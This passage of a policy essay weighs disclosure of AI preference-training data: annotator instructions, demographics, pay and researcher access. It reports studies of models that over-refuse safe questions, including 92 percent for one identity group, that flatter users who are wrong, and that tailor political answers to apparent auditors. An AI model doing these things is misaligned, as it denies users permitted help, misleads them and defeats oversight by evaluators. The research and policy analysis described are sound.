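The instructions and the mix of feedback are the hardest fields to decide on, because competitors would learn the most from them and the EU already lets developers keep the mix of data sources secret. If lawmakers had to drop one requirement, it should be the exact mix. A list of the kinds of feedback, without numbers, would still show whether people, models or programs did the judging. Without the instructions, nobody outside the company can tell whether annotators were following Rule 12 or their own views.

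### Hiding small groups

The 12 annotators in "other European countries" are six people in Portugal, four in Ireland and two in Malta. Publishing "Malta 2" might let a colleague identify both, so the form groups any country with fewer than 10 annotators. Leaving out only Malta would not be enough, because a reader could add up the other countries to get 898 and subtract that from the total of 900.

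NVIDIA's table shows how easily a breakdown by country can expose small groups of annotators. It has a dash for countries that supplied no annotators and 0.0 percent for those that supplied some but less than 0.05 percent. Qatar has 0.0 percent for coding. Since the whole project had about 6,400 annotators, Qatar supplied no more than three for coding, if the percentages count people.

Pay figures can also identify people, because the lowest and highest wages in a full range may each belong to one person. The form therefore omits the bottom and top tenths of wages and includes no pay figures for the group of 12. Combining fields creates more small groups. For example, 41 people may judge answers in Polish, but if only three of them are doctors, a table of languages by profession would expose those three.

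For languages, the form can list "fewer than 10" without grouping languages together. One person may work in several languages, so the counts don't add up to 900 and readers can't work out the exact number by subtraction. A Maltese hospital would still learn that almost nobody had judged answers in Maltese.

### Public release or controlled access

The remaining choice is how much to publish beyond this page, and how much to show only to researchers or regulators.

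| Option | Cost to the developer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | One sentence | The public learns almost nothing |
| Description | About a page, mostly from existing records | Flattering generalities; exposure of small groups |
| Instructions | Editing each version before release | Copying; help for people trying to evade refusals |
| Sample | Checking each record for private or dangerous content | Unrepresentative examples |
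| Full dataset | The same check on every record, and consent from users | Permanent loss of privacy and commercial value |
| Access for vetted researchers | A secure system and staff to run it | Leaks; a choice of friendly researchers |
| Access for regulators | Answering requests | Leaks; too few experts to examine the material |

If checking a record takes two minutes, checking 300,000 takes 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. Checking a sample of 1,000 takes about 33 hours. If the regulator picked those records at random, it could estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, how often annotators preferred a refusal. The sample would reveal little about rare subjects or small languages, so researchers would need the full dataset to study them.

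Shen and colleagues also describe "membership access", in which someone submits a text and learns whether it was in the training data. A chatbot user could use this to learn whether paid annotators had rated her conversation. The developer would have to confirm that she wrote the text, because otherwise someone else, such as a suspicious husband, could submit it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that secrecy about training data makes it harder for researchers and auditors to learn how the data affect a model's safety. Controlled access could let them examine the data without public release. The EU already has such a procedure for social media and other very large online platforms. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator vets researchers who want a platform's data to study risks to society. The researchers must be independent of commercial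 interests and able to keep the data secure, and the platform can object if a request would expose trade secrets. The procedure doesn't cover AI training data as such, so lawmakers would have to extend or copy it.

Researchers could study preference data on the developer's own servers and take away only results that cover at least 10 annotators. This would let them follow annotator IDs across records to look for a dissenting minority, which no public release could safely allow. The regulator should choose the researchers, and the developer should be able to check their results for secrets but not block findings it dislikes. Such a system would be expensive, so it makes sense only for the largest developers.

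## Would disclosure be useful, and to whom?

Researchers would gain the most from disclosure of preference data, because they have already found serious faults in the few datasets they can read. Someone who mainly wants to know how a model behaves would usually learn more by testing it. Annotators, business customers, rightsholders and regulators each need only part of the material, and would benefit only if they can act on it.

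### What an audit of Anthropic's data found

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF, the comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic had released two years earlier. Developers had by then used the dataset to train more than 200 models. The researchers read a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 answers that annotators had preferred as the more harmless of two, and sorted them into three groups:

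| What the preferred answer did | Share of 4,200 |
|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
| Failed to perform, for example by talking nonsense or misunderstanding the question | 44.5% |
| Complied with the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

The annotators followed their instructions. Both answers were often bad, and they picked the less harmful one. But a model trained on these choices may learn that confused answers are safe.

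To see what models do learn from the data, the researchers trained three small, older models with no previous safety training. After training on the helpfulness data alone, the models refused at most 1.4 percent of unsafe requests. After training on the full dataset, they refused 44 to 63 percent of unsafe requests, but also 16 to 34 percent of safe ones.

The models refused questions about some groups more often than others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, where annotators were trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness data. The researchers therefore wrote safe questions covering 50 such terms. One of the models, GPT-2, refused 92 percent of the questions about African Americans and 20 percent of those about older people. When they retrained it without any prompts containing the terms, it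 refused less often for almost every group.

These results don't show how Claude behaves. The models were tiny by current standards, and the software counted any answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so some refusals may have been confusion. Only one person labeled each conversation.

The audit's findings required different amounts of disclosure. A random sample of 1,000 records would have been enough to estimate that 10 to 14 percent of the preferred answers were proper refusals. The training experiment required the full dataset. A one-page description would not have revealed either problem unless Anthropic had already looked for it.

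### Finding preferences that nobody thought to look for

Early studies tested preferences that researchers had listed in advance. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 23 features of the answers in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data to predict which answer in each pair annotators chose. Their predictions were right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as those of a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. This result helped make human feedback the usual explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong.

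A fixed list can't reveal a preference that nobody put on it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to propose principles that might explain a set of choices. An AI annotator then applies the principles, and the researchers measure how often its choices match the people's. The method could reconstruct something like Rule 12 from the records, though a principle that predicts a choice isn't necessarily the reason for it.

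The broadest analysis so far is *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), which covers seven datasets. Their method has three steps:

1. Software converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
2. A language model looks at examples of each difference and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers discard descriptions that don't fit new examples.
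3. A statistical model estimates how much each difference changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where the public votes on answers from competing models. Community Alignment is a dataset from annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
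| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Developers often mix datasets, and combining HH-RLHF with LMArena would train a model on opposite preferences about refusals. The best evidence that reading preference data can lead to a repair comes from Movva and colleagues, who read the LMArena examples and found that voters often rejected a proper refusal in favor of unsafe content. They reversed the choice in the 1,000 clearest cases and trained a small reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, and it did no worse on other tests.

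A journalist could easily misread such a table, for example by taking the sustainability result as hostility to environmentalism. But 75 percent of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left, and the examples suggest that the annotators disliked answers that brought up sustainability when the question was unrelated.

Two other findings bear on what a developer should disclose. Community Alignment kept annotator IDs, which allowed the researchers to estimate that 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, while the majority preferred bullets. Without the IDs, the minority's choices would have looked like noise. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions but captured different preferences. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's came from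 one model that the researchers had told to express diverse values. A description of preference data should therefore include how the developer generated the answers, because annotators can only express preferences about the ways the answers differ.

A developer could run this analysis on its private records and publish only the table, which might be short. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used 21 categories of preference to explain choices on Chatbot Arena, and 50 human raters picked "other reason(s)" only 8.35 percent of the time. But the analysis is incomplete, since the features that Movva and colleagues found captured only about two-thirds of the predictive power of an ordinary reward model. A regulator would also need the records to check that the developer hadn't left out an embarrassing row.

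### What 58 percent would show

Suppose researchers find 2,000 pairs in which only one answer agrees with the user's stated view, and annotators chose that answer 1,160 times, or 58 percent. If annotators had no preference, chance would typically move the result about 1.1 percentage points away from 50 (the standard error, or the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000). The observed gap is 8 points, about seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

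The calculation assumes that the 2,000 choices are independent. If 20 people made 100 choices each, and the correlation between one person's choices was 0.05, the gap would shrink to about three standard errors. That would still be good evidence of a preference, but the preference might reflect the habits of a few busy annotators.

Even a firm 58 percent doesn't prove that annotators like flattery, because users are often right. The total could conceal this pattern:

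| User's view | Pairs | Agreeing answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,200 | 840 | 70% |
| Wrong | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,160 | 58% |

These annotators prefer to correct users who are wrong. Annotators might also have chosen the agreeing answers because they were clearer or more complete, so researchers would have to compare pairs of answers that were otherwise similar.

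Real datasets contain some of this pattern. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader score how much each answer agreed with the user and judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human labels on about 92 percent of test items.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
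| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, but not always. When users made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. They work at Meta, which has an interest in that conclusion, and they did not train any models on the human choices. Still, they reported the Chatbot Arena exception, which runs against their employer's interest.

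### From a weak preference to a flattering model

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze an idealized version of RLHF in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(the original model's probability) × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 58 percent preference corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.32. Take a model that agrees with wrong users half the time, give it just two possible answers, and set β to 5. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of exp(5 × 0.32), or about 5, and the model now agrees 83 percent of the time.

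That result assumes the reward model learned only the overall average. If it also learned to tell correct users from wrong ones, the relevant figure is the 40% in the table. The difference in reward is then about −0.41, and the same training cuts agreement with wrong users from 50% to 12%. So the same 2,000 choices could produce a model that flatters users or one that corrects them, depending on what the reward model learned.

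The effect also depends on the original model. If it agreed with users who were wrong only 1 percent of the time, the harmful version of the reward would raise the rate to just under 5 percent. Shapira and colleagues point out more generally that training has little to amplify when a model is confident of the facts whatever the user says. In their experiments, rewards often favored agreement, and the models' behavior shifted as a result.

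### What released reward models reveal

Testing a reward model can show what it learned from its training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five released reward models on questions where each had scored the right answer higher, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. On multiple-choice math problems, the models then scored the user's answer higher between 25 and 87 percent of the time. Two models of similar size from the same developer, Skywork, did so 25 and 51 percent of the time. The one that did worse on math did better on a set of plausible-sounding general questions, so a single test would have given a misleading ranking.

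In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched more widely. They had ten open reward models score every word or fragment in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 each, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores differed considerably, even between models from the same developer. The models also gave systematically low scores to references to some identity groups, including Black people and Jews. The researchers suspect that harmlessness training caused this, which would fit the imbalance in HH-RLHF, where such words appear mostly alongside attempts to provoke the model. Movva and colleagues doubt whether one-word answers reveal much about ordinary conversations.

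A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, poses the most serious problem for the claim that preference data explain behavior. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data, yet when the two scored answers to the same question, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama model favored "Freedom".

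The researchers then trained pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and even that did not close the gap with reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen. These experiments used small models and covered only two kinds of values, so they don't show that pre-training outweighs preferences in general. But someone with all 77,000 records could not have predicted which word would win without also knowing the base model.

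### Testing the finished model instead

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it without the developer's permission or private records. In another part of their study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 3,298 test messages to 14 models and measured how often each endorsed a claim it should have challenged. The rates ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. The researchers then added a paragraph about the user before each message, as a chatbot with memory might. This raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. No one could have found these differences from preference records alone, because the researchers added the paragraph after the models were trained.

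Tests have their own weakness because models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 answers from six leading models, which all leaned left by default. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. When asked to guess who the default asker was, the models named an auditor, researcher or academic. A standard political test may therefore partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to suit researchers.

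Testing is still the better way to find out whether a model flatters people or refuses too much. Preference data help researchers decide what to test beforehand and how to fix the model afterward. Chehbouni and colleagues knew to ask about identity groups because they had seen the imbalance in the data, and Movva and colleagues could repair a reward model because they knew which 1,000 choices to reverse. Testing a chatbot also cannot show who judged its answers or under what conditions.

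### What instructions can show

A leak in 2025 gave the public a rare look at guidance for people who helped train Claude. Charles Rollet's *A leaked list shows which websites were used to improve Anthropic's chatbot* (Business Insider, 2025) describes a spreadsheet from the data vendor Surge AI. Surge had left it in an open Google Drive folder, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that workers could use when writing prompts and answers, including Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic, and more than 50 they had to avoid, including The New York Times, Reddit and Stanford.

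Unlike Anthropic's public summaries, the list showed where some human-written training material came from. It didn't explain why Harvard was acceptable and Stanford wasn't. According to Tom's Guide, the most likely reason is licensing or copyright concerns, and it notes that Reddit had sued Anthropic over its alleged use of data. The list also didn't include rules for choosing between two answers, so it could not have explained why an annotator preferred one of them.

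beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that its vendor, Surge, made the document "without our involvement". Surge declined to comment on that claim. If Anthropic was right, it could have published every instruction it gave Surge, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index asks, and the public would still not have seen this list. A disclosure rule should therefore also cover instructions that vendors write themselves.

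A week before Rollet's story, Sam Blum reported in Inc. that Surge had left an internal safety document public. His headline, cited in the online encyclopedia article *Surge AI*, included the phrase "What Chatbots Can and Can't Say". A document on that subject is much closer to Rule 12 than a list of websites is.

Instructions for AI judges can be just as revealing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rubrics for values such as empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", which an outside reader would spot. The researchers then picked 20 values that were likely to reward agreement and trained a small model on two rubrics for each, one favoring the value and one favoring its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent when the rubric favored the value and 36.9 percent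 when it favored the opposite. With 20 values picked at random, favoring the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

But an annotator with good instructions can still judge badly. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model judged answers under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded sycophancy. Someone who had read only the constitution would have expected the opposite, so outside reviewers also need at least a sample of the choices.

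### Data workers

Annotators need to know who the client is, what it pays the vendor, and how much of that reaches them. In January 2023, TIME reported that Sama, an outsourcing company, paid Kenyan workers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label toxic text for OpenAI. Sama's contracts with OpenAI set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Some of the difference covered Sama's other costs, but the workers could hardly have argued about their share without knowing the contract rate. That June, *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (Meyer, 2023) described annotation in general as "tedious, poorly paid, and sometimes baffling".

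Pay now varies too much for an average to be very informative. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of $4 million a day, or about $133 each, but that average combines specialists with people who work an hour or two. In a small 2025 survey of American data workers by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, an advocacy group, the median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Many of the workers also spent hours waiting for tasks, usually unpaid. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce that $15 to about $13.60. A law that required developers to publish hourly pay would have to specify whether waiting counts as working time.

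A disclosure that covered only wages would miss employment status, which also matters. In a May 2025 story that *Surge AI* also cites, the Los Angeles Times reported an accusation that Surge had misclassified its workers as independent contractors, who generally have no right to overtime or a minimum wage.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI developers, published sourcing guidelines in 2022. It recommends paying at least a local living wage, testing tasks before launch, and giving workers clear instructions and ways to raise problems. The guidelines are voluntary, but a disclosure rule could require developers to say which of them they follow for each vendor. Annotators could then cite that published promise in a complaint.

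Working conditions may also affect the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who share the same conditions may develop the same bias. If a whole team is tired, for example, its members might all favor answers that are quick to read. They would agree with one another, so the usual quality check would miss the problem. The paper proposes a way to look for this bias but does not measure how common it is. If the bias is common, a business customer has a practical reason to care about the vendor's deadlines.

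Publishing wages could also hurt the people it is meant to help. A client that sees $3 an hour in one country and $7 in another may move the work to the cheaper one. That is an argument for combining disclosure with a minimum standard.

### Companies that build on models

The developer of the Polish-language hospital assistant should begin by testing the model in Polish, and can then use disclosure to decide where to test more thoroughly. If only two people had judged Polish answers, the developer would want its own Polish-speaking nurses to check many more conversations than if 200 had. It would also want to know about any rule on medical advice, so that it could tell whether a refusal was a fault or a policy.

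However, some of the risk comes from the company's own design. The sycophancy tests suggest that if the assistant adds a patient's profile before each question, it may agree too readily with some patients. The model's developer can't describe that effect in advance for every product. A company that trains its own reward model on open data has to consider the base model as well as the preferences, given the differences between Gemma and Llama.

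### Rightsholders and regulators

Rightsholders mostly need to know the sources of prompts and written answers, and have little use for records of who preferred which answer. Bloomberg would have learned from Surge's list that annotators could draw on its articles. It might not have learned this from the EU's public summary, because the Template requires a list of scraped websites and copying a paragraph by hand is arguably not scraping. Tom's Guide reports warnings from experts that courts may not distinguish sharply between material used for pre-training and for fine-tuning in copyright cases. Rightsholders would also need evidence that someone had used a particular work, because a list of permitted websites doesn't prove that anyone opened them.

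A regulator can do more with the records than any other user, because it can demand whatever is missing. It could order a developer to analyze its private data as Movva and colleagues did, then check the results against a random sample. If the developer had a reward model, the regulator could submit the same request on behalf of different groups and compare the scores. This would test for discrimination more directly than reading annotators' demographics. It would also require staff who can run the test, and public confidence that the regulator is looking for discrimination and not, as China's rules allow, for disobedience.

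### When disclosure laws change conduct

Research on older disclosure laws suggests that information is useful only if it reaches people when they are making a decision. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil compared policies such as nutrition labels and reports of toxic emissions. They concluded that a policy works only when people use the information in their everyday choices and the disclosing organizations improve in response.

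Mine safety illustrates why the audience for a disclosure matters. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mining companies include safety violations in their financial reports, even though the government already published them online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) found that citations for violations then fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, compared with mines whose owners did not have to report. The financial reports had put the same facts in front of investors. OpenAI's EU summary is on a general help page and has no such audience.

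The closest parallel to annotation is the law on forced labor in supply chains, because there too someone else usually employs the workers. Since 2012, California has required large retailers and manufacturers to publish what they do to prevent slavery and trafficking among their suppliers. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (She 2022) found that companies increased their checks and that their suppliers' human rights performance improved. The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 is less encouraging, because a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps, and an independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40 percent of eligible companies were not complying. A law on annotation would have the same weakness if it let companies answer that they do not know what their vendors pay.

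Some famous successes of disclosure also look less certain on reexamination. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the result did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway. To avoid a similar error, anyone evaluating an annotation disclosure law would need to compare companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't.

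*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) makes a more basic objection. It argues that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, and that transparency achieves little when the people who see a problem have no power over those who caused it. Systems also change, so a disclosure may be out of date. Ananny and Crawford would rather hold the whole system of people and machines to account than look for the truth inside one component.

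The experiments with Llama and Gemma support them, since the preference data were only one component and could not explain the difference. The LMArena repair partly answers them, because researchers found a fault in the data and showed how to reduce it. They had the records, the skill to analyze them and a model they could retrain. An annotator in Nairobi who reads in a public summary that her vendor pays less than its rivals has none of these. To get a raise, she would need the help of a union, a labor inspector or a client that cares about its reputation.
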